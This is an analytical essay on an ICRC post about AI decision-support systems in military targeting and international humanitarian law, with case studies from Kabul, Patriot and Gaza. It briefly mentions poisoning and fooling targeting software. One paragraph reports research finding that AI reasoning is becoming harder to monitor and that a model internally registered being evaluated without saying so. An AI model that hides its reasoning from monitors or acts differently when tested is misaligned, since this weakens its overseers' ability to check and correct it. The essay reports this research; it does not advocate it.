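# Ruben Stewart on AI in military decision-making and the law of armed conflict

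## Ruben Stewart, AI decision-support systems and the law of armed conflict

Ruben Stewart is a former New Zealand Army officer who advises the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation, on technology in warfare. His main text on artificial intelligence (AI) is *Algorithms of war* (2023), a post for the ICRC's law and policy blog that he wrote with Georgia Hinds, an ICRC lawyer. The post is about software that helps military personnel make decisions, including whom and what to attack. Stewart and Hinds dispute the claim that such software will necessarily protect civilians. They base their argument on how a military staff plans an attack and on what international humanitarian law (IHL) requires during that planning. IHL limits how parties may fight a war and protects people who are not, or are no longer, fighting.

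### Stewart, Hinds and the ICRC

According to the ICRC's page *Ruben Stewart*, Stewart has worked in conflict settings for over 20 years, first as an army officer and then as a humanitarian. He has worked from East Timor to the Middle East and the Horn of Africa, including in Afghanistan, Iraq, Yemen and South Sudan. Much of his work involved dealing directly with fighters. His title in October 2023 was Military and Armed Group Adviser. By April 2025 he was the ICRC's adviser on technology in warfare, and its page on him still listed that title in August 2026. He has a master's degree in international relations and, according to the same page, is finishing another in the law of armed conflict.

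His other posts for the ICRC are mostly about the danger war poses to civilians, and only partly about technology. In *The NSAG handbook* (2023), Stewart and his colleague Celia Edeline presented a guide to urban warfare for non-State armed groups. They argued that sparing civilians depends largely on a group's intent and less on its means, although groups often use limited means as an excuse. In *From "total war" to "total defence"* (2025), Stewart went back to the Napoleonic Wars to warn that states which draw civilians into national defence also expose them to attack. A third post, *The shifting battlefield* (2025), surveys drones, sensors, AI and other new means of war. In *Algorithms of war*, Stewart and Hinds link to the handbook for armed groups when they advise users to check AI output against several other sources.

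Hinds advised the Australian government on international law and served as a reservist officer in the Australian Army before she joined the ICRC, where she works on autonomous weapons, AI and other new technologies. The 2023 post does not indicate who wrote which part. Its pages on planning read like a staff officer's work, and Hinds reused some of its legal passage almost word for word in her 2024 article, *A (Pre)cautionary Note About Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision Making*. This only hints at how they divided the work, so the argument as a whole belongs to both of them.

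Their employer, the ICRC, describes itself as neutral, impartial and independent, and has offices in over 90 countries. It assists people in armed conflicts and also works on the law, most recently with a report of 1 December 2026, *The Concept of Military Objective under International Humanitarian Law* (2026). The 1949 Geneva Conventions name it as a body that may offer its services to the parties to a conflict, and Stewart and Edeline point out that this includes armed groups. Such access depends on discretion. In a 2024 Swissinfo interview, *We have a unique opportunity to regulate autonomous weapons*, Hinds explained that the ICRC generally does not comment in public on particular uses of weapons in ongoing conflicts and raises them confidentially with the parties. Consistent with this practice, *Algorithms of war* names no AI system in use in a current war, and its two battlefield cases,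 from 2003 and 2021, are American operations that US officials had already discussed in public.

### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Stewart and Hinds define an AI decision-support system as a computerised tool that uses AI software to display, combine or analyse data, and sometimes to make recommendations or predictions, in order to help people make decisions in war. The definition is wide enough to cover both a map that marks vehicles AI has spotted in drone footage and a program that proposes a whole plan of attack. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on military AI defines an autonomous weapon system as one that selects and engages targets without further human intervention after someone activates it.

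A program might sift satellite pictures, phone records and drone video and give an analyst a list of 40 buildings, ranked by how likely each is to house an enemy headquarters. The analyst can open the file on the top building, disagree with the ranking and ask for another day of surveillance before anyone fires a weapon. By contrast, an operator might launch a munition over a district to hit whatever matches a stored profile, such as the shape and heat of an armoured vehicle. The operator has picked the district and the profile, but the munition's sensors and software determine which vehicle it hits and when. According to the ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), people who use such weapons will probably not know who or what the weapon will strike, or when and where.

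Decision-support systems and autonomous weapons may use much the same computation. An image-recognition model that helps to rank buildings could, with some adaptation, guide a munition. With decision support, however, a person still decides, at least formally, whether to act on the output. The argument of *Algorithms of war* concerns what that person can know and do.

Decision-support tools have drawn less attention than autonomous weapons, though by 2026 they were arguably more pressing. The IHL specialist Yéelen Marie Geairon wrote in *Deciding under algorithms* (2026), another post on the ICRC's blog, that armed forces were using AI mainly in planning, targeting and assessing the effects of attacks. The tools do not make the decisions, but a planner who starts from a software-generated list of 40 buildings will spend the day on those 40 and may never consider a building that the software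 left out.

### One planned strike under three rules

Suppose an army's analysts believe an enemy headquarters has moved into the ground floor of a five-storey apartment block. The block is at the top of the software's list, and a planner proposes bombing it tomorrow.

The rule of distinction, set out in Article 48 of the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (1977), known as Additional Protocol I, allows a force to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. An apartment block is a civilian object, and becomes a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. If enemy officers who used the block as a headquarters left last night and do not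 plan to return, it is a civilian object again, wherever it ranks on the list. In a paper on autonomous weapons, the ICRC (2026) argued that the weapons' generalised target profiles are poorly suited to buildings that are military only because of how they are used, since the status of these buildings depends on context. An analyst with a ranked list can at least look for that context.

Article 57 of the Protocol, which sets out the precautions in attack, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, reads this as a duty to make a proper effort, since nobody can guarantee certainty. A planner who has doubts about the block must get more information before attacking, and a raid on mere suspicion violates the rule of distinction.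 The planner can check the block against a no-strike list, a database of places that forces must not attack. But Hinds notes that most civilian objects appear on no such list, so the block's absence from it does not show that the block is a lawful target.

The duty to verify can also favour the use of AI. On Quéguiner's reading, an army need not own sophisticated reconnaissance equipment, but it must systematically use the most effective means reasonably available to it. This supports an argument, reported by Hinds, that IHL might require a force that has a decision-support system to use it where feasible. A planner who ignored a working tool and bombed a building that the tool would have shown to be full of families would have to explain that decision.

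If the headquarters is there and surveillance also shows that about 30 people live upstairs, Article 57 requires all feasible precautions in the choice of weapon and tactics to avoid, or at least minimise, harm to them. A heavy bomb would bring down the whole block, while a smaller one might wreck only the ground floor, and the flats might be half empty at midday. Hinds thinks AI is comparatively well suited to modelling the effects of an attack, because armed forces have data from tests and simulations to feed it. She expects much less of software meant to predict what an enemy will do or infer the purpose of a person's act. The planner must also consider other targets. If knocking out a radio mast outside the town would give a similar military advantage, Article 57 requires the army to attack whichever of the two puts civilians in less danger.

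Under the proportionality rule, the planner must then give up the attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2012) write in *Proportionality in Attack (Rule 14)* that state practice has made this a rule of customary law in both international and non-international conflicts. Suppose even the small bomb would probably kill ten residents. Article 57 sets no ratio for weighing those deaths against the military advantage. They may well be excessive if the headquarters consists of two clerks with supply records, but a commander might judge differently if officers in the building were directing an offensive that day. Because the rule concerns the harm the planner expects beforehand, applying it properly depends heavily on the quality of the estimate. If the software missed the top two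 floors and estimated only 12 residents, a disproportionate attack could look lawful to everyone planning it.

Even after approving an attack, the army must give effective advance warning if it may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. It must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. Quéguiner adds that someone must update the information if time has passed since the planning. He accepts quicker procedures for targets that appear suddenly, as long as they leave room for practical precautions. But he cites Human Rights Watch's account of Iraq in 2003, according to which American estimates of civilian harm usually worked rather well for attacks planned in advance and much less well for sudden ones, where there was no time to be precise.

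All of these duties fall on people. Quéguiner holds intelligence services responsible for information that proves unreliable, and decision-makers responsible when they have good intelligence but err through incompetence, negligence or bad faith. He wrote in 2006 with human analysts and their sources in mind. Hinds told Swissinfo that an inquiry into an attack involving AI could look at whether the commander acted reasonably in relying on the system's output and took all feasible precautions.

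### The claim that Stewart and Hinds dispute

*Algorithms of war* appeared on 24 October 2023, when ChatGPT was less than a year old and people often predicted that AI would revolutionise warfare. In it, Stewart and Hinds challenged assertions that decision-support systems "will necessarily result in greater civilian protection and IHL compliance". The word "necessarily" makes this claim rather easy to dispute. The two name nobody who makes so strong a claim, and the supporters they mention early in the post say only that the tools could help to protect civilians in certain circumstances.

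Stewart and Hinds accept that weaker claim. IHL obliges commanders to base their decisions on information from all the sources available to them, and for fighting in cities the ICRC recommends including open sources such as the internet. AI can help collect and analyse this information more widely and quickly. Stewart and Hinds also repeat the ICRC's conclusion that it could in this way help people make better decisions, with less risk to civilians. In the case of the apartment block, AI might pick up a message in which a resident mentions that the neighbours have not left.

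They also see room for tools designed solely to protect civilians, such as software that detects and tracks civilians and alerts forces to their presence, or that recognises the distinctive emblems, including the red cross, that mark specially protected people and buildings. They present these as suggestions and describe no such system in use, so it is unclear how much one would help in the field.

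To rebut the word "necessarily", Stewart and Hinds need only show that the tools can fail civilians in ways that users will not reliably catch. They do not try to show that the tools do more harm than good overall, which would take different evidence. They argue that AI systems make errors because of poor data, enemy deception or the complexity of the software, and that users often cannot trace these errors. They also argue that people tend to accept a machine's output without looking for reasons to doubt it, especially when time is short. Finally, they argue that speed, probably the advantage that supporters of these systems cite most often, takes away time a commander could use to watch the building for longer, understand who is in it, and find an alternative to bombing it.

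## Whether a commander can check an AI recommendation

Stewart and Hinds advise checking AI output against other sources. That would be sound advice for any information in war, but they think it matters more for AI because, as the ICRC had already argued, AI output may be extremely difficult, and at times impossible, to verify.

### Bad data, deception and compounding errors

Some of the failures that Stewart and Hinds list come from ordinary bad data. Face-recognition software has misidentified people with darker skin, and navigation software has routed drivers without accounting for changed road conditions. A targeting tool might use a map that still shows a barracks where a clinic opened last year. Other failures are caused by an enemy, who can poison a system by planting false examples in its training data or fool a trained system with inputs designed to be misclassified. Stewart and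 Hinds suggest that an attacker could conceivably alter a targeting system's code so that it labels school buses as enemy vehicles. They cite no case of this in war, but armies have long used decoys, and an enemy who knows that the software looks for radio traffic can leave a few transmitters running in an apartment block.

They also warn that a small fault in one program's output skews the output of each program after it, until nobody can trace where the mistake began. They give no figures, but suppose one program spots staff cars in drone footage, a second links phones near the cars to known officers, and a third infers that the block is a headquarters. If each step is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, all three are right about 86% of the time (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95). With five steps the figure is about 77%, so more than one recommendation in five contains a mistake.

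Errors are rarely independent, though. If the same smoke spoils the evidence for all three programs, their mistakes fall on the same cases, and the chance that all three are right goes up, to 95% if they always fail together. Correlated errors therefore make a chain more reliable, but they weaken cross-checking. Two sources that are each wrong 5% of the time are both wrong in one case in 400 if their errors are independent, and in one case in 20 if they always fail together. Satellite pictures and drone video count as two sources, but a good decoy will fool both, and an enemy will try to fool every source at once. The advice to consult several sources helps only to the extent that they would fail for different reasons, so a phone call from a resident may be more useful than a third camera.

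### GPT-4 and the happy numbers

In *Algorithms of war*, Stewart and Hinds argue that AI systems behave in ways that neither users nor developers can explain. The paper's weakest evidence is a study of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading language model in 2023, whose success at a mathematics problem fell "drastically, and inexplicably" from 83.6% to 35.2% in three months.

The study, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared the March and June 2023 versions of the model. The prompt for each of the 500 questions asked the model to reason step by step and count the "happy numbers" in a short range. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 is happy because 1² + 3² = 10 and 1² + 0² = 1.

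Chen and colleagues had a partial explanation. The March version wrote out its steps as instructed, in answers that averaged more than 2,000 characters. The June version ignored the instruction and gave only an answer, averaging 10 characters. Compared with asking the questions without the instruction, including it raised accuracy by 56.6 percentage points in March but only 3.2 in June, which implies that the two versions scored about 27% and 32% without it. By that measure, GPT-4 did worse in June because it had stopped writing out the steps it needed to reach the answer, not because it had become worse at happy numbers.

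The best-known criticism of the study concerned another task, telling whether a number is prime. According to TechTalks' *The truth about ChatGPT's degrading capabilities* (2023), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor noticed that all 500 numbers in the first version of the test were primes. The March model almost always guessed "prime" and the June model "composite", and when they tried 500 composite numbers the decline disappeared. In a later summary, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) reported that behaviour had changed but found no evidence of lost capability, which also fits the happy number results. They probably went too far in AI Snake Oil's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* when they called all the models "equally awful", because on Chen and colleagues' revised test, which was half primes and half composites, the March version was right 84.0% of the time and the June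 version 51.1%.

"Inexplicably" was therefore the wrong word, and the example is now dated, since the leading models of late 2026 solve famous open problems in mathematics. It is still useful because a supplier updated a widely used product, and outsiders had to run tests to find out how its behaviour had changed. An army that approved such a tool in March and used it in June would have relied on a version it had not tested.

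Progress in mathematics weakens the point about compounding errors, but it doesn't defeat the wider argument. If each step were right 99.9% of the time, a chain of five would be right 99.5% of the time. But a computer can check a proof line by line, and nobody is tampering with the axioms. An analyst has no such checker for the claim that a building is a headquarters, and the enemy is trying to make the wrong answer look right. A more capable model might notice that the radio traffic is too regular, or that nobody brings food to the building. It would still depend on what the sensors picked up, and where the enemy controls that, correct reasoning leads to the wrong building. A high average score is weak evidence of reliability here unless the testers included an opponent who was trying to lower it.

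### Asking the software for its reasons

A commander who cannot verify an answer might be able to inspect the reasoning behind it. Many image-recognition programs give none, but large language models can write theirs out. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) suggests that this written reasoning may be getting less useful. Lindsey describes an Anthropic team that studies what happens inside AI models. The team's main aim used to be a full account of the mechanisms of neural networks, but it has moved towards research that can help with safety immediately or within about 18 months, partly because models may now do more of their reasoning without writing it out. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of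 GPT-5.6 Sol.

Researchers can also try to read a model's internal activity directly. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to turn another's internal activity, which consists of long lists of numbers, into text, and a second to rebuild the numbers from that text. If the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals, the text must have carried much of the information. In checks on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method revealed cases in which the model's internal activity indicated that it was being evaluated but its output did not mention this. But the training rewards accurate rebuilding and does not explicitly reward faithful explanations, so the researchers corroborated their findings by other methods. A planning staff will seldom have the time or skill to do the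 same. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many techniques for monitoring AI are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output unquestioned, and sometimes increase trust in a wrong recommendation. Even with a perfectly faithful explanation, a planner would learn that the software ranked the block first because of twelve radio signals, but would still not know whether the enemy had planted them.

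### Automation bias in doctors and cadets

The second argument is about the user's automation bias. Stewart and Hinds' evidence from medicine is an experiment that Dratsch and colleagues published in *Radiology* in 2023. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the design. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product, though no such product existed. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

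| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced readers got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The gap somewhat overstates the harm from wrong suggestions, because the figures in the middle column probably include some help from correct ones. It is fairer to compare readers with their own results without AI. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) did this with nine readers, who assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. Where the AI had flagged an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI and in only 7 of 30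 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI. The groups were tiny, but experience helped in both studies.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a 2026 trial with real patients, provides evidence on the other side. The researchers could not tell the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help from those of physicians who did not, which suggests that the physicians were not simply copying. But a trial with real patients can hardly give physicians false advice on purpose, so it reveals little about whether they would have caught it.

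The medical evidence may overstate how well a commander could check a recommendation. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer more as an output becomes harder to check. A radiologist can look at the mammogram, but a commander with a ranking compiled from phone records, drone video and satellite pictures may have nothing comparable to look at. As a rough illustration, the three-step chain that goes wrong 14% of the time would go wrong about 8% of the time if an analyst caught its mistakes as often as the very experienced radiologists rated correctly against wrong advice, and about 11% if the analyst did no better than the inexperienced ones.

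Experiments with a military task are rarer. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to label pictures of aircraft as friendly or hostile within seconds. Participants then saw advice, sometimes wrong, from either an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. Those with the least background in AI switched after an algorithm's advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. People with a moderate background apparently deferred to the algorithm most, though switching is not a mistake when the advice is good.

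Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice in 3.9% of trials, against 9.0% for the public. Those percentages include trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, Kahn and colleagues estimate that the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

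They suggest that military education and training in AI explain the gap, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task in practice rounds, although the gap remained after a statistical adjustment for this. The experiment could not measure errors of omission, where someone fails to act because the system raised no alert. In targeting, one such error would be failing to look for the families on the two floors that the software missed.

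Another of their results looks unreliable. They report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which would make distrust of algorithms a much more common problem than excessive trust. But they counted anyone who did not switch answers as rejecting the advice. Their 516 cadet trials are close to the total number of easy rounds in which cadets would have received any AI advice (236 cadets, five rounds, four conditions out of nine, so about 524). Many of the supposed rejections therefore probably came from cadets whose first answer already agreed with the algorithm.

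### The Patriot shootdowns

Stewart and Hinds take their military example from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when Patriot, an American air-defence system, twice misclassified friendly aircraft as attacking missiles and fired on them. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that one aircraft was American and the other British, and that three crew members died. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic and that "the operators were trained to trust the system's software".

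Stewart and Hinds reasonably quote this as one of the major shortfalls, but the Defense Science Board listed it as part of one of three. The other two were that the electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed very poorly and that weak communications could leave a battery "very much alone". The Board added that there was often too little data to determine exact causes.

It also judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Two friendly aircraft among eleven engagements would account for the 18% friendly-fire rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called "unacceptable". The difficulty was that real targets were rare. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. Software that mistook only one sortie in 4,000 for a missile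 would have raised about ten false alarms, more than the number of real attacks. Anyone searching a city of apartment blocks for a handful of headquarters faces the same problem.

Whether this was automation bias is debatable. The crews did what the army had taught them to do, and Kahn and colleagues argue that when procedures lead soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the organisation is at fault, not the operator's psychology. Patriot in its automatic mode was also closer to an autonomous weapon than to a ranked list of buildings. But the case does show that a person at the console is not much of a check if that person has learned to defer to the machine. Training can therefore produce excessive trust as well as reduce it, as it perhaps did at West Point. The Board called for more operator control, and for new software, displays and training to support it. In 2016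 the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, was still reporting that training did not prepare operators for complex engagements.

### Human error as the yardstick

People also make terrible mistakes on their own, sometimes by ignoring software. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, the American warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, and everyone on board would have survived if the crew, under extreme stress, had not rejected that output.

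The fair comparison is therefore between people with the tool and people without it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, while wrong advice made them less accurate than they were without it. Judging by those results, whether a tool helps overall depends on how often it is wrong, so better tools should strengthen the case for using them.

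Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people commit more automation-bias errors with a system that is constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Even so, a more accurate tool can let fewer errors through. If a tool errs 10% of the time and its users catch half of the errors, 5% of its recommendations are uncaught errors; if it errs 1% of the time and they catch none, only 1% are. But this assumes that the errors occur by chance. An enemy who has learned how to fool the tool can cause them deliberately, when users have learned from months of good results not to doubt it. The same trick may also work on every headquarters that runs the same software, whereas an enemy who fools one human analyst still has to fool the next.

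## Whether faster decisions endanger civilians, from Kabul to Gaza

The third argument in *Algorithms of war* is that AI tends to take away the time planners need to check the software's choice of building when they doubt it. Armies value tempo, the speed at which a force makes and carries out decisions, especially relative to its opponent's. Stewart and Hinds warn that a higher tempo often puts civilians at greater risk. Forces therefore sometimes practise tactical patience, deliberately delaying the use of force to learn more and reduce civilian harm.

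### What a commander gains by waiting

Extra time lets a commander see more. Some militaries build up a pattern of life, an assessment of who is present in an area and how they move and behave. An hour of drone video can show who is in an apartment block on a Tuesday morning, but someone has to watch for longer to learn that children come home at one o'clock or that the courtyard fills on Fridays.

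Stewart and Hinds conclude that nobody can speed up this assessment. Filming can't be sped up, but AI could shorten the analysis. An army that has already filmed a district for a month could use it to search the recordings in minutes. They respond that old footage is unreliable when people have just changed their habits.

Time also helps a commander understand what the drones show. Stewart and Hinds quote Dwight Eisenhower's remark that plans are useless but planning is indispensable. A staff that spends two days working out how to attack the block learns which road the ambulances use and where the enemy would probably go next. A commander who gets a finished plan from software in two minutes lacks that knowledge and may not notice when the plan no longer fits the situation.

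Waiting also creates options. Another unit can move into position for a raid, so the army doesn't have to bomb the block. The army can warn the residents, who can take shelter, stock up on food and water, or leave. The commander may decide not to attack at all. Much of this has to happen well before the final decision, so Stewart and Hinds insist that time matters throughout the chain of decisions.

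### Eight hours in Kabul

Their example of haste is the American drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021, which killed ten civilians, seven of them children. They do not suggest that AI was involved. Three days earlier, a bombing at Kabul airport had killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghan civilians. General Kenneth McKenzie said his forces then received more than 60 reports of imminent threats in 36 hours (U.S. Central Command, 2021). Many mentioned a white Toyota Corolla. On the morning of the 29th, as many as six drones were watching a compound that analysts linked to ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State. A white Corolla arrived at 8:52 and the Americans followed it. They hit it with a missile at 4:53 in the afternoon, when it was parked in a courtyard about three kilometres from the airport.

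The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* describes how the team misinterpreted his actions that day. His boss handed him a laptop bag, which matched intelligence about the airport bomber. He filled containers with water because the supply at his home was unreliable, and the team mistook the containers for explosives.

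McKenzie told reporters that this was "not a rushed strike", because the team had followed the car for eight hours. Later in the same briefing, he said they "did not have the luxury of time to develop pattern of life". Stewart and Hinds quote only the second remark. Both can be true, because a team can follow a car around a city for eight hours without learning what its driver normally does. A drone operator told Coffee or Die, a military news site, that analysts watch some targets for weeks or months. Over a week, the team might have seen Ahmadi repeatedly take water home without an explosion.

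But the official inquiry did not blame lack of time alone. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, found no violation of the law of war. According to the summary in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), he attributed the deaths to execution errors combined with communication breakdowns and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for existing beliefs.

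Watching for longer can make this bias worse. Suppose the team began with odds of 1 to 10 that the driver was a bomber, and treated each ambiguous act, such as taking a bag or loading a container, as twice as likely from a bomber as from an innocent man. After five such acts the odds would be 32 to 10, a probability of 76%, and after ten acts the probability would be about 99%. If an aid worker would have done all these things just as often as a bomber, they were not evidence either way, and the team should have stayed at 1 to 10. Another eight hours of watching would only have made the team more certain. To counter the bias, Said recommended procedures that included having someone argue against the team's theory.

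Kabul is a good argument for slower decisions, but it is also an argument for faster analysis, because some of what the team needed to know was available that afternoon. One child was visible on video two minutes before the launch, but according to CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike*, nobody noticed at the time. Just Security cites press reports that CIA analysts had seen signs of children and could not tell the team in time. The team also did not know that one of the buildings Ahmadi visited was his employer's office. Faster processing might well have helped. Software that detects civilians, which Stewart and Hinds themselves suggest, might have spotted the child in two minutes when tired people did not.

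### Whether AI can buy patience

Supporters of AI can reply that if software speeds up the slow preparatory work, commanders will have more time before they decide whether to fire. Stewart and Hinds anticipate this claim and answer that it risks oversimplifying targeting, since people need time at every stage. Their answer is a little too sweeping, because some stages are drudgery. An analyst probably learns little about a neighbourhood by converting video files by hand.

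The time AI saves helps civilians only if the army uses it to protect them. Suppose a unit keeps two drones in the air around the clock, giving it 48 drone-hours a day. Its analysts can prepare two targets a day, so it can watch each for 24 hours. Then new software lets the same analysts prepare 20 targets a day. If the commander wants to attack all 20 the next day, the unit can watch each for only 2.4 hours. Watching all 20 for 24 hours each would take ten days, and the commander would have to explain to superiors why the expensive software had not led to more attacks.

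The same software could also have the opposite effect. If the unit had started with 20 weak leads and the software helped its analysts discard 18 of them, the drones could spend all day on the remaining two. How long drones can watch each target therefore depends on whether AI shortens or lengthens the list. The example is crude, because one drone can sometimes watch several neighbouring buildings, but surveillance capacity is limited in practice. McKenzie said that limited resources had kept his forces from tracking anyone else in Kabul as closely as they tracked the Corolla.

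Delay can also lead to deaths. If the Corolla had carried a bomb and the Americans had watched it for another day, the bomb might have killed far more people than the missile did, and ISIS-K did fire rockets at the airport the next day. Stewart and Hinds do not recommend waiting in every case. The military doctrine they quote calls for careful planning when time is available and there is no advantage in acting sooner. This leaves out the hard cases, in which acting sooner does have an advantage. Small Wars Journal calls strikes in a short window of opportunity "dynamic" and notes that they rarely leave time for the full set of checks. A commander can sometimes make waiting safer, as the Americans did by closing the airport gates, which slowed the evacuation but exposed fewer people to an attack.

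AI may also speed up decisions so much that nobody has time to wait. In *The shifting battlefield*, published in May 2025, Stewart wrote that AI can cut the time between detecting a target and striking it from minutes to seconds. He accepted that current systems are generally designed to support human decisions, but warned that support "can become substitution" when decisions come too fast for people to oversee. This goes further than the 2023 post, in which a hurried commander understood less of what was going on, because now the commander has in effect stopped deciding. Stewart also mentioned reports that AI had recommended targets with apparently limited human review, though he did not say whose army was involved.

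### How fast Israel produced targets in Gaza

The most detailed reports of this kind are about Israel's war in Gaza. Stewart and Hinds published their post 17 days after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, before the main press investigations, so readers can now test their argument against evidence from Gaza that they did not have.

Two legal scholars, Omar Yousef Shehabi and Asaf Lubin (2024), soon made similar points about Gaza in an article for the Lieber Institute at West Point, which is also called *Algorithms of War*, like the ICRC post. They worried that commanders only partly understand the statistical correlations behind a recommendation, and they quoted other scholars' warning that systems built for speed and scale make restraint difficult. They also cautioned that very little was publicly known about Israel's programs.

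Two of these programs, Gospel and Lavender, have dominated the debate. Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) points analysts to buildings and other objects with a possible military use, while Lavender deals with people. The best-known figure for their speed comes from Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff of the Israel Defense Forces (IDF). In a June 2023 interview quoted by The Jewish Press (2024), he said the IDF's AI-supported Targeting Directorate had produced 100 new targets a day during the fighting of May 2021, compared with 50 a year in the past.

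Taken literally, this is a 730-fold increase. But Kochavi had earlier claimed much less. According to JNS's *IDF identifies 'as many targets in a month as it did in a year'*, he told a conference that AI let the IDF's intelligence staff produce a year's worth of targets in a month, a 12-fold increase. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) estimates Gospel's output at about 200 targets in 10 to 12 days, or at most 20 a day. Ynet's *Seek and destroy* puts the directorate's output at about 150 a day early in the war that began in 2023. These figures measure different things. The increase was probably large, but AI is unlikely to account for all of it, because the directorate employs hundreds of people and an army gathers more intelligence at war than at peace.

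In *Expedient or Reckless?*, war crimes researcher Elliott tried to work out from the IDF's own announcements how carefully it checked its targets, since the number of targets alone does not show this. The air force reported hitting 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours of its campaign, or 36 an hour. Elliott guessed that about ten military lawyers were on duty for targeting at any one time, which would give each lawyer about 17 minutes per target. He found it implausible that they could review so many targets diligently.

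A former military lawyer named Cox replied in the comments that not every target needs a lawyer's review, and that good training lets commanders settle many legal questions themselves. Another difficulty with the calculation is that, by Ynet's account, the directorate entered the war with several thousand targets already identified, so many of the 3,600 may have come from files that analysts had compiled without time pressure. Elliott allows for this, but says that each target still needed a fresh estimate of civilian harm. He is right, and Stewart and Hinds' point about old footage applies here, since a file from August would not show that a family had taken in relatives in October.

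### Lavender and the 20-second check

The allegations about Lavender come from +972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation with the Hebrew-language site Local Call. It relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, whose accounts Fortune (2024) said it could not verify. According to these officers, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant, based on how closely they resembled known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. They said it marked 37,000 people at its peak.

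About two weeks into the war, the officers said, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of its choices and found 90% of them correct. The army then allowed officers to adopt the list without examining the evidence behind each name. One officer, whom +972 Magazine calls B., recalled spending 20 seconds on each target to make sure the person was a man, and doing dozens of these checks a day.

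Sixty checks of 20 seconds take only 20 minutes of a day, so a lack of time does not explain why the checks were so short. At an hour each, 100 analysts working ten hours a day could have checked all 37,000 names in 37 days. An hour may still be too little to establish that somebody is a militant, and the analysts had other work, including estimating civilian harm. But the officers describe the short checks as a choice. One said it was not worth investing an officer's time in a junior militant, and B. recalled superiors shouting for more targets. If they are right, Lavender saved a great deal of time and the army used it to attack more people, like the commander with 20 targets and two drones.

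Ten per cent of 37,000 is 3,700 people. A later post on the Lieber Institute's site similarly infers that thousands of civilians may have been misidentified. This is a reasonable first guess, but it could be too high or too low. If the staff checked 300 names and found 30 errors, sampling error alone would put the true rate between about 6.6% and 13.4%, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people.

The cut-off score matters more. B. said it changed all the time, and that on days without enough targets the army attacked people with lower scores. Lowering the cut-off should add more mistakes, and at times the list filled up with police officers and civil defence workers. A sample drawn at a strict cut-off would therefore understate the errors in the full 37,000. The staff also tested whether people were affiliated with Hamas, which is a vaguer question than whether the law allows an attack on them. Even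 when the name was correct, an attack could hit the wrong person, since a militant might have given his phone to his son.

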